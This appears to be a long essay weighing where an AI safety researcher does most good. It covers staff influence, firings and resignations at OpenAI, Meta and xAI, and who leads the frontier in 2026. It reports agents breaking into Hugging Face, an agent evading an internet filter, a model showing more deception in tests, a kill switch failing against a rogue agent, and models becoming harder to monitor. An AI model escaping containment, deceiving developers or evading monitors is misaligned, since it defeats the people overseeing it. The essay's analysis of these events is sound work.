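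The new staff seemed to have good backing. According to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026), an internal Meta memo called keeping the company's systems safe and trustworthy "foundational". Li and Song were to report to Nat Friedman, a senior executive in the division, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of Meta's research lab FAIR.

About four months later, Meta let go of the people it had hired from Virtue AI. Gold (2026) reported on 2 October, in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, that Meta spokesperson Andy Stone attributed the departures to clashing work styles and said "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". People Matters' *Meta hired an AI safety team* names all three founders among those who left. Only Meta has given a public explanation so far, and it is vague enough to cover either a dispute over a launch or an argument about meetings.

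It's also hard to say what safety work Meta does now. Stone told Gold that the division remains focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk, but gave no staff numbers and named no projects. The Future of Life Institute's July ranking doesn't help, because its evidence predates the Virtue AI team's arrival. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that developers, rather than an outside regulator, should decide how fast to go, according to the Korean news report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). Without an outside regulator, Meta's own safety staff would matter more.

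The Meta case is a weak test of Shlegeris's argument. The team specialised in the security of AI products, which Meta wants for commercial reasons, and no report suggests that its members quarrelled with Meta about catastrophic risk. The deal may also have failed for reasons unrelated to safety, since founders often dislike working for a big company. The case does count against the idea that arriving as a group, with senior managers and an announcement, makes a safety job secure. People doing work that Meta said it wanted lasted about four months, so someone doing work that it merely tolerates can't count on lasting longer.

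### How long she would last

Neither job lasted long. Kim spent 17 months at xAI but only about two of them on safety full-time. An applicant to a less careful lab should therefore consider how long she would be there as well as what she could do each year.

In the invented example, a sixth safety employee at a less careful lab was worth 0.00016 and a 201st at a careful lab was worth 0.00012, assuming both stayed equally long. If an employee's value builds up evenly over time, the less careful lab is the better choice only if she would last more than about three-quarters as long there. For example, if she would stay at the careful lab for four years, she would need to last about three at the other. If she lost her job at the less careful lab after one year, the careful lab would have been three times as good a choice.

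If she builds a safeguard that runs by itself, it could go on protecting people for years after she leaves, as long as somebody keeps it working and nobody removes it. At a lab where she was one of seven safety staff, there might be nobody left who cared to do that. This is another reason for a small safety team to prefer measures that need little upkeep, and to make sure that at least two people understand each one.

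### Successes that nobody reports

Journalists hear about lawsuits and sudden departures. They are much less likely to hear about a team that follows Shlegeris's advice, because a safeguard that takes little effort and that no colleague notices isn't newsworthy. The team also has good reason to keep quiet, since the company tolerates it partly because it causes no trouble.

Some invented numbers show why hearing of no successes is only weak evidence that few people succeed. Suppose that twenty people across the industry work in this position, and that each success has a 2% chance of reaching the newspapers. If ten people succeed, there is an 82% chance that the public hears of no successes. If only two succeed, the chance is 96%. Hearing of none is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely when two people succeed as when ten do. The reported failures are more useful for learning how these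 jobs go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

Safety staff at the same companies may have had a few successes. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a new coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid tests that European law required, and that Musk had to intervene. If that happened, somebody's objection presumably reached Musk in time. Kim's lawyers don't say whose it was, and the objector could point to a law, which most safety staff can't. xAI also tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities in 2025, though it released the model that July without publishing the results. Its safety team had two or three people, which suggests that a handful of people can at least get tests run, even under a manager like the one Kim describes. Meta's safety framework has improved, but the Future of Life Institute's reviewers linked the company's shift in attitude to a change in leadership.

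None of these is a clear case of a few concerned employees adding a safeguard the company would otherwise have lacked and keeping it in place. If there is one, people who work at the labs would know of it. Before accepting the second offer, the researcher could ask each of the six people already on the safety team to name a safeguard they built that is still running and say who could switch it off. She could also ask how many people have left the team in the past two years and call some of them.

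## Influence on leaders and culture, in small and large labs

A safeguard that gets in nobody's way can run without the leaders' attention, but somebody senior has to agree before a lab postpones a launch, stops a training run or gives its safety team more computers. Whether they agree to a safety employee's request depends on who hears her, who has the power to delay a release, what the leaders already believe, and how much they would lose if she and her colleagues left.

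### From a concern to a decision

Safety employees can reach a lab's leaders more easily than one might expect, but three who did could not get them to act. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, urged Sam Altman to "pivot to safety" by putting more resources into safeguards and pulling back on new products. Altman claimed to agree, but very little changed, Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*. In 2026 Mikita Balesni discussed his proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable with an OpenAI board member and a senior executive, according to Hindustan Times. Devin Kim says he briefed Elon Musk at xAI three days before losing his job.

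Someone also needs the power to delay a release and the ability to use it. OpenAI has at least three bodies that oversee safety: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. But leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, and a review achieves nothing if the lab can launch without it. Before removing Altman in November 2023, the board had found that he hadn't been open with it about several matters, including a breach of protocols set by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal review body. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* takes this account from an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees.

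Leaders who listen to warnings and could stop a launch may still see no reason to stop it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, thinks the company's approach starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes this from his resignation essay. Someone with that outlook can take every warning seriously and launch anyway, expecting to solve the problem afterwards. A leader who thinks one mistake could be irreversible would wait after the same warning. A safety employee may therefore have to change a leader's mind about whether the lab can fix problems in time, which is much harder than proving that a problem exists.

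Leaders have reason to fear losing staff, but this doesn't always help safety. When the board removed Altman, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back in charge within days. Staff at an AI lab have probably never used more power than this, and they used it against the board that was supposed to supervise him.

Because a concern can fail at so many points, 80,000 Hours seems right to treat influence on a lab's culture as a bonus and not as the main reason to join. If the researcher with two offers would do useful work at a lab even if its culture never changed, she can take the job and hope to change the culture too. A job that makes sense only if she changes the leaders' minds is much riskier.

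### Whether a small lab is easier to change

In a comment on *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, someone who calls himself Ray argued that influence was a reason to prefer Anthropic to Google DeepMind, because Google DeepMind is larger and more bureaucratic and so harder to influence. He had spent at least tens of hours trying to learn about and influence the culture of both companies.

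Ray's main worry was that decision-making processes can be "fake". A company can hold safety reviews and consult its researchers while its actual decisions follow its commercial incentives. He didn't think people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind fully understood this. The problem seemed fixable to him at Anthropic, where the leaders nearly shared his concerns and many staff did. He thought Google DeepMind was too large and complex, and had too few concerned staff. He thought Anthropic was still below the threshold for a good enough safety culture, and that it would be good for the world to have at least one lab above it.

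Suppose a lab's culture becomes good enough once a certain number of its staff will back a safety objection that costs the company money. As an invented example, say a small lab's shortfall is uncertain and follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 people and a standard deviation of 30. One extra person then has about a 1.1% chance of being the one who brings the lab up to that number. At a large lab with a mean shortfall of 500 and a standard deviation of 200, the chance is about 0.009%, or roughly 120 times smaller. Someone who joins the large lab to improve its culture would need to think that fixing it is worth about 120 times as much as fixing the small lab's.

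One person's chance of tipping the balance depends on how far the lab is from the threshold, not on its size. A large lab that was only 20 people short would offer the same 1.1% chance as the small lab. The gap between the labs also shrinks if the applicant knows less about the large one. With a standard deviation of 500, one extra person there has a 0.05% chance of tipping the balance, and the small lab's advantage falls to about 22 times that chance. The calculation assumes that the number of concerned colleagues decides a lab's culture. If a handful of leaders decide it, adding one person below them changes little at either lab.

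A small lab may also grow. If it doubles its staff every year, the people who were there when a safety employee joined make up only a quarter of it two years later, even if none of them leaves. She would have to win over the newcomers too, or hope that the lab keeps hiring people who already agree with her.

Other commenters thought Ray and others underrated Google DeepMind. One pointed out that it had thought more about international coordination than Anthropic had. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had supported an international research centre for AI modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and its governance team, led by Allan Dafoe, had written about how countries might cooperate. Google DeepMind had also engaged publicly with arguments that AI could destroy humanity. The same commenter cautioned that Google controls Google DeepMind, so it isn't clear how much Hassabis's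 or Dafoe's views count. His impression was that Google had been neutral on or opposed to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill of 2024, while Anthropic eventually decided that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Another respondent accepted Ray's pessimism about the big decisions Google DeepMind might make, but thought that a few more researchers there wouldn't worsen the race between companies, even if they couldn't end it. That is a good defence of taking a research job there, though it offers no hope of changing the company.

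Events since 2024 have helped both sides a little. The labs' talks about an industry body to test models before release began with an essay by Hassabis, so his interest in cooperation had some effect. Ray had also said that to persuade him Anthropic had crossed the threshold, its leaders would have to spend social capital explaining publicly why the problem is hard, and plan to advocate, at least in some circumstances, a global shutdown lasting twenty years or more. They have done some of the explaining. Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Wiblin, and wrote in September 2026 that if labs let AI improve itself at all, they must do it very carefully. But Anthropic has since dropped its pledge to pause alone, and no leading lab advocates anything like a twenty-year shutdown. By Ray's test, Anthropic is still below the threshold, and it isn't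 obviously closer than when he wrote.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

OpenAI has the longest record of safety staff trying to influence a lab. Ray cited OpenAI as the case where his pessimistic predictions had come true.

In 2023 OpenAI gave its new superalignment team four years to find out how to control AI more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. Few safety staff have had that much standing, but their team reportedly never got the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised. Both resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) report in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*.

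OpenAI then disbanded the team. Fortune (2024) names eight more people who left after the two leaders, including another co-founder, John Schulman. That autumn the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team, which worked on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, and his colleague Rosie Campbell left, saying they could be more effective outside the company.

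In the month Leike resigned, OpenAI gave way on the agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising it. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that after Vox exposed them, Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had removed the provision from its recent exit papers. OpenAI didn't give Leike the fifth of its computing power it had publicly promised, but that would have cost far more than deleting a clause, so the contrast doesn't show that journalists have more influence than chief scientists. Anyone hoping to influence a lab should consider how much her request would cost it, even if the lab has already made a specific public promise.

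Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems for two years, left in July 2026, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

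One argument for this arrangement is that many dangers arise while a model is in training, and safety staff who belong to the research organisation may learn about a risky training run before it starts. But one person is now responsible for both progress and caution, so a conflict between the two may never reach anyone higher up. With a separate head of safety, the chief executive would at least know about the disagreement, even if the safety side lost. OpenAI's actions over the next three months give some support to both views.

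### Training pauses and a shelved release

In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement-learning training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

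According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

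On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports that Jain said the model had done badly on alignment tests and shown more deception. OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day, so it still had a new model to sell. But a lab gives up a lot when it cancels a flagship model because of its own safety tests, and OpenAI did this after safety had moved under research. The cancellation counts against the view that OpenAI ignores its safety staff.

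Nobody has reported that staff pressure caused either the pauses or the cancellation. OpenAI has attributed them to the incidents and the test results. Outside pressure had also grown a great deal since the hack, which gave the company another reason to be seen acting carefully.

But safety employees can affect a decision without campaigning for it. People at OpenAI built the alignment tests, ran them on GPT-6.1 Astra and reported a bad result, and the company acted on it. Without them, or with less competent people in their jobs, the model might have been released on schedule. They deserve less credit if the company's leaders would have noticed the problem anyway, and after the summer's hacks the leaders might have.

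OpenAI treated the earlier GPT-6 Astra differently. Tomek Korbak had investigated why models of that generation had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, and he raised concerns, but OpenAI released the model in September. One possible explanation for the difference is that GPT-6.1 Astra misbehaved in tests, whereas poor monitorability makes misbehaviour harder to catch later, a problem that is easier to put off dealing with. If that's right, a safety employee has more influence when she can turn her worry into a test that the next model might fail.

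By November, OpenAI itself was saying that safety requirements had affected its schedule, according to the Russian edition of Inc. OpenAI had also introduced Control Room, a system that lets staff see the computing jobs models run inside the company and stop dangerous ones.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Three days after cancelling the release, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who were among its most influential safety staff. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was coordinating work on his proposal across companies. Wang helped lead the team that wrote safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

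The firings followed a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI investigated, and its security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Hindustan Times reports that a week later OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the three deny being its source.

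Each of them says OpenAI gave a different reason:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, which he regarded as his job.
- Balesni says the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says it was for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

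OpenAI told Forlini, for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three researchers, including several violations of its rules on handling information. It says Signal wasn't an approved tool, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the firings. It doesn't object to Wang's access in itself. The company hasn't said publicly what the rest of the misconduct was. Its statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) added only that its work needs "a high degree of trust".

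It's hard to say who is right. The shifting and unwritten reasons look like pretexts, and OpenAI has faced this kind of accusation before. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. But employers often have legal reasons not to publish what a former employee did, and disappearing messages look bad during a leak inquiry. Zvi Mowshowitz found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* he allows that OpenAI may have had good reasons.

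The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". If so, the three could have acted in good faith under the rules as they understood them, and OpenAI could have judged them by stricter rules.

Korbak describes fear among his former colleagues, which probably comes partly from not knowing which conversation got him fired. The letter asked OpenAI to write down how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would take little effort and would help more than another statement that the company welcomes debate. The researcher with two offers could ask either lab for its written rules on this before she signs.

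OpenAI's leaders have welcomed some of the fired employees' ideas. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, later proposed limits on AI development for the whole industry, and Altman warmly praised the proposal. Pachocki had worried publicly about unmonitorable designs before the firings, so he may have needed no persuading. But Balesni had presented a similar proposal to him, and an employee can influence a lab and lose their job there within the same few months.

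### Robinson and Sharma resign

Robinson published his essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after the firings. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. That work gave him close knowledge of how the company turned test results into decisions.

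He objected to the method OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which is to release a system, find out what goes wrong, and strengthen the safeguards. He argues that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. Besides the Hugging Face attack, he pointed to a case where a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, as Tom's Hardware reports. He wants labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that no single error causes a disaster. OpenAI replied that it does pause training and hold back models when it needs to slow down.

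Both could be true. OpenAI paused after agents had attacked another company, which closely fits Robinson's description of OpenAI. The GPT-6.1 Astra case fits less well, because OpenAI found the problem before the release.

Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety have to come from outside the companies. His conclusion is discouraging because he wrote part of the rules, although people who leave a job tend to think they were right to leave. He also acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his own.

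Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February 2026 is harder to learn from because he didn't specify why he was leaving. He led the Safeguards Research team, and his farewell letter warned that "the world is in peril". According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he described pressure to set aside what matters most and a world facing several crises besides AI, and that he planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

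Sharma's letter doesn't support connecting the departure to Anthropic's new policy, which took effect two weeks later without the pledge to pause. The letter is some evidence that staff at the most careful lab also feel commercial or other pressure, because people rarely write such things about a workplace that always acts on its values. But it names no decision that anyone could check. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week as Sharma, objected specifically to advertising in ChatGPT, so readers could judge whether she was right.

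### Pressure from many staff at once

An employee on her own is easy to ignore or dismiss, so some staff have acted together. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed an open letter. They asked the companies not to retaliate against people who raise safety concerns, to give staff an anonymous way to report them, and to allow open criticism and stop using agreements that prevent it. By Sherry's count, only four of the signers still worked at OpenAI and one at Google DeepMind.

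Two years later, in the summer of 2026, 1,386 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", about a hundred times the earlier number. Wang described the petition as asking the American government to pace AI development, while the Wall Street Journal described it as a call for an international effort to slow down so that safety research could catch up. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 of the signers were OpenAI employees. Wang guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all frontier lab staff.

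Most of the signers can't have been safety staff. Glass.ai counted 373 safety employees at four labs earlier that year. Even if the real number were twice as high and all of them had signed, more than 600 signers would have had other jobs. That matters because labs probably find it hardest to replace the people who make their models more powerful. OpenAI accepted losing three well-known safety researchers in one afternoon, but it might be much more reluctant to lose three hundred engineers.

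Signing a petition is a much weaker step than threatening to leave, though. The petition was addressed to governments, so no company had to answer it, and many signers own shares that would lose value if their employer fell behind. The word "pacing" did spread, and by September Altman and Amodei had both endorsed the idea. But by then METR had published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral. The petition may have made the two leaders more receptive, but the timing suggests that the attack and the public alarm mattered more.

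Wiblin argues that labs fear their own staff's disapproval because it makes talented people harder to keep and hire. This is plausible, but the same fear can also work against safety. Some of the people a lab most wants to hire want to build the strongest models in the world, and a lab that slows down may lose them to one that doesn't. Fear of losing staff pushes a lab towards whatever its most valuable employees want. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, and he returned as CEO after most employees threatened to leave.

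One of Wiblin's recent examples is Anthropic, which quietly circulated a draft federal law under which only the Commerce Secretary could ask a court to stop a dangerous training run. The government would have had to prove an imminent risk, and any stop order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most state AI safety laws. After fierce criticism, Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, and the company promised to rewrite the part about state laws. Wiblin thinks the rewrite still wouldn't let states halt a model, and he urges Anthropic's staff to object.

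Critics therefore got part of what they wanted within weeks, though it isn't known how much of the credit belongs to staff. The episode also shows a limit on staff influence at Anthropic, the most careful lab. Because Anthropic promoted the bill privately, it was very hard for employees to object until someone leaked it. Wiblin's example from OpenAI is the October dismissals, which he suspects were made on a pretext. Google DeepMind's staff have also been petitioning against their no-criticism clauses, but so far Google has changed only new contracts.

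Staff have also taken their worries to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and employees feared they would put profit first. Anonymous sources are a weak basis for estimating how many employees hold these views, but two dozen is a lot, and neither company's reply disputed that the models are hard to make safe.

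OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this costs it money, and that it had already delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security.

One option under debate is for the labs to keep such models for internal use only. Safety staff have so far won authority mostly over releases, through tests before a launch, reports published with it, and officers who can postpone it. If the strongest models never launch, those powers don't apply to them, but the models could still deceive their developers or break out of a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". To affect an internal model, a safety employee would need a say over when training starts and what the company's own staff may use it for, and she would have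 to win that say without customers or regulators seeing the model.

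## Closeness to the frontier

Building a monitoring system, or having a say over when training starts, matters more at a lab whose models could do serious damage. But safety work can also make a lab more successful, and a stronger leader may push its rivals to hurry. The same safety job could therefore prevent more harm at a leading lab than at a trailing one, and also do more to speed up the race.

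The marginal-value model represents a lab's position as p, the chance that its systems are the ones that matter. Suppose, as before, that the careful lab offering the researcher a job has a p of 0.3. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the less careful lab is the better choice only if its p is above about 0.17. If its models are as strong as the careful lab's, its p is well above that. If they are half a year behind, whether its p is high enough depends on which danger she has in mind.

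Misuse doesn't require the strongest model. In a controlled test described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Z.ai's GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security fixes that hadn't reached users yet. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it where Z.ai can't monitor its use. Stronger models can do more. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown Firefox flaws, and OpenAI offers it only to security customers it has approved.

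Loss of control is a greater risk at frontier labs, because a model that can outwit its developers will probably be among the most capable of its time. Someone who worries mainly about misalignment should therefore give a trailing lab a lower p than someone who worries about misuse, such as password theft and home-made weapons.

### A careless leader and careless equals

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris gives different advice depending on whether the careless company is clearly ahead or about level with several others.

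If the less safety-conscious lab is clearly ahead, it reaches each dangerous capability first, and a more careful lab behind it does less good by perfecting the safeguards on its own weaker models. A safety employee who joined the more careful lab might then do most of her good through research, and only if someone at the leading lab could use it.

If the labs' models are about equally capable, a catastrophe could start at any of the careless labs. Careful labs have models just as strong to study, so they can do the research that everyone shares, but only a careless lab's own staff can install safeguards on its models.

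It may be hard to tell which position a company is in. One reader of the post pointed out that labs keep important facts about their capabilities private, so no lab can easily establish that another is far ahead. The reader also struggled to imagine a lab giving way to a leader it considered irresponsible. They suggested finding a way for labs to prove a lead without revealing how they got it, perhaps along with enforceable promises to yield to a lab that had done so.

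### Who leads in late 2026

Public evidence of how close labs are to the frontier comes mostly from benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many of them into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026. The median model during that period stayed on top for about seven weeks.

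Those figures count a change of leader even when a company replaces its own best model. In the scores Epoch AI published in mid-2026, OpenAI's models led from August 2025 to June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro was ahead. Another edition of the scores would give Google two more weeks. Globaia, an undated dashboard built on Epoch's data, counts 12 changes between labs since GPT-4, which is roughly one every four months. A lab's lead therefore tends to last longer than a model's, but not nearly as long as most people stay in a job.

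The table gives each lab's best model on the index in June 2026 and the lab's grade from the Future of Life Institute. The lag is the time between that model's release and the first release of any model that scored at least as high, calculated from Epoch's scores and dates.

| Lab | Best model by June 2026 | Score | Lag at release | Safety grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | none | C |
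| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | under 2 months | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 2 weeks | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 4 months | D+ |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 6 months | D- |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 months | D- |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 5 months | not graded |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 8 months | F |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 8 months | F |

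Gaps of a few points mean little, because Epoch's uncertainty range for Muse Spark, 151 to 162, overlaps with the range for GPT-5.5 Pro. The order of the top labs has also changed since June. In late October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the rival Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to the German report *Anthropic legt nach* (t3n, 2026). A couple of weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with a score of 65. Fable 5.2 also set the record on Epoch's index, at 174, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then matched it.

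By late November, according to Zvi, Astra was three points behind Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and Google's Gemini 4 Neon was four behind. Fable leads only at its most expensive setting. One setting lower, the top models tie at 62, Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Individual benchmarks don't have a consistent winner either. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat the earlier GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon on a long programming test, while Carbon came first at automating office work.

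OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are about level at the frontier, so Shlegeris's picture of a clear leader doesn't fit. They are also less like the careless company in his scenario than like another of his categories, a fairly reasonable developer in such a rush that it implements safeguards badly. OpenAI cancelled a flagship release because of its own alignment tests, which a company that ignored misalignment wouldn't have done.

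The labs with the worst safety grades trailed the frontier in mid-2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, and never by less than four, between 2023 and about the end of 2025. It found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been closer since January 2026, trailing by an average of four months, or 8 points. The latest models may have widened that gap again, since Zvi wrote in November that nobody had yet released an open model of Fable's class. Meta and xAI have both released models since the ones in the table, so they may have caught up somewhat, though Meta's newest in November was a cheap model for repetitive tasks.

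In late 2026 it is therefore hard to find a real lab that matches the researcher's second offer, with models about as strong as the leaders' and almost no safety staff. xAI fit that description in July 2025, when its safety team had two or three people and Grok 4 scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, the same as OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 moved ahead a month later. Someone who had joined xAI that summer because its models were level with the best would have been at a trailing lab by the following spring.

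### Whether computing power predicts position

A job lasts years, so a safety employee needs to know which lab will lead when models become dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. Seven weeks at the top of an index is weak evidence of that. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Xu looked instead at talent and ownership of computers, and these favored Google DeepMind over Anthropic, which rents its computers.

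Two years later, Google DeepMind has been first at times, as in November 2025 and October 2026, but it hasn't built a lasting lead. Anthropic is at the top and still rents its computers. Xu said only that Google could plausibly take the lead, and it may still do so, but so far owning the computers hasn't been decisive.

Across labs, the computing power used in training also predicts scores poorly. Epoch estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4 and OpenAI about 6.6 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-5, though it labels these estimates speculative. If they are right, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power for a lower score. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5, DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5's score with about a seventh of its computing power. The link looks stronger between countries. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing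 power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and every model at the top of Epoch's index up to the end of 2025 was American. The two countries also differ in talent and money, so computing power can't explain the whole gap.

The computers that labs have today will also matter less over time. The computing capacity added each year has grown about 2.5-fold annually since 2024. If that continues and nobody retires old machines, today's computers will make up only about a sixth of the total in two years. A lab's ability to pay for new computers would then matter more than what it already has, and Anthropic was about to raise money by listing its shares in November.

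Xu's worry that a supplier might keep its computers for a rival project has become more concrete, though. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, one of Anthropic's suppliers is now Musk's SpaceXAI, which builds competing models. Musk used to call Claude "evil", but he changed his mind about Anthropic in July 2026. He could change it again, but SpaceXAI presumably expects to earn more by renting computers to a rival than by training its own models on them, and it would lose that income if it stopped.

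Short leads may also stop being harmless. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 174 with Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 1.6 points a month, so a seven-week lead amounts to under three points. If AI systems start doing the research and progress runs three times as fast, a lab seven weeks behind would trail by nearly eight points, about as far as open-weight models have trailed this year. Two labs that look level now could therefore become a leader and a follower even if the time between them stayed the same. For that reason I would take seriously the possibility of a careless leader, even though the current rankings don't show one.

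### The case for keeping a careful lab ahead

So far position has affected only the value of safeguards. It also affects whether making a lab stronger is good or bad.

80,000 Hours presents the argument that having a responsible company at the frontier can be good. Such a company could show the industry how to test and govern powerful models, and do safety research on systems that outsiders can't access. If it found that its own models were dangerous, people would have reason to believe the warning. It could also use its strongest safe models defensively, such as to improve computer security or watch for risks elsewhere, though 80,000 Hours notes that people dispute whether this would work. It could lobby for good laws, share its findings with rivals, or even merge with them. All of this either requires being at the frontier or works better there. 80,000 Hours compares the position to a tightrope,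 since the company has to keep developing powerful AI while giving enough priority to reducing the risk.

There is also an argument that hurrying does less harm than it seems. If AI companies slow down while the world keeps building computers, a later developer could scale up very suddenly, and researchers would have less time to work with models that resemble the dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. An unusually responsible company that moved faster might also discourage less cautious projects from entering the field.

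Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab is the first to build the decisive system and 40% if a careless one is. Work that makes the careful lab one percentage point more likely to be first reduces the overall risk by 0.2 points. But if the same work makes every lab hurry, and the hurry adds more than 0.2 points, the overall risk rises. The benefit also depends on how much riskier the rivals are. If their risk is 25%, the same work reduces the overall risk by only 0.05 points, and a much smaller amount of hurry cancels the benefit.

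In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, Chughtai accepts that making your lab more powerful might be good, but warns that this can't be true of all labs at once. People at several labs may each believe that theirs ought to win, and at most one group is right, yet each group's work speeds up the others. An applicant who is convinced that her future employer deserves to lead should ask whether she would have believed the same of the other lab if its offer had arrived first.

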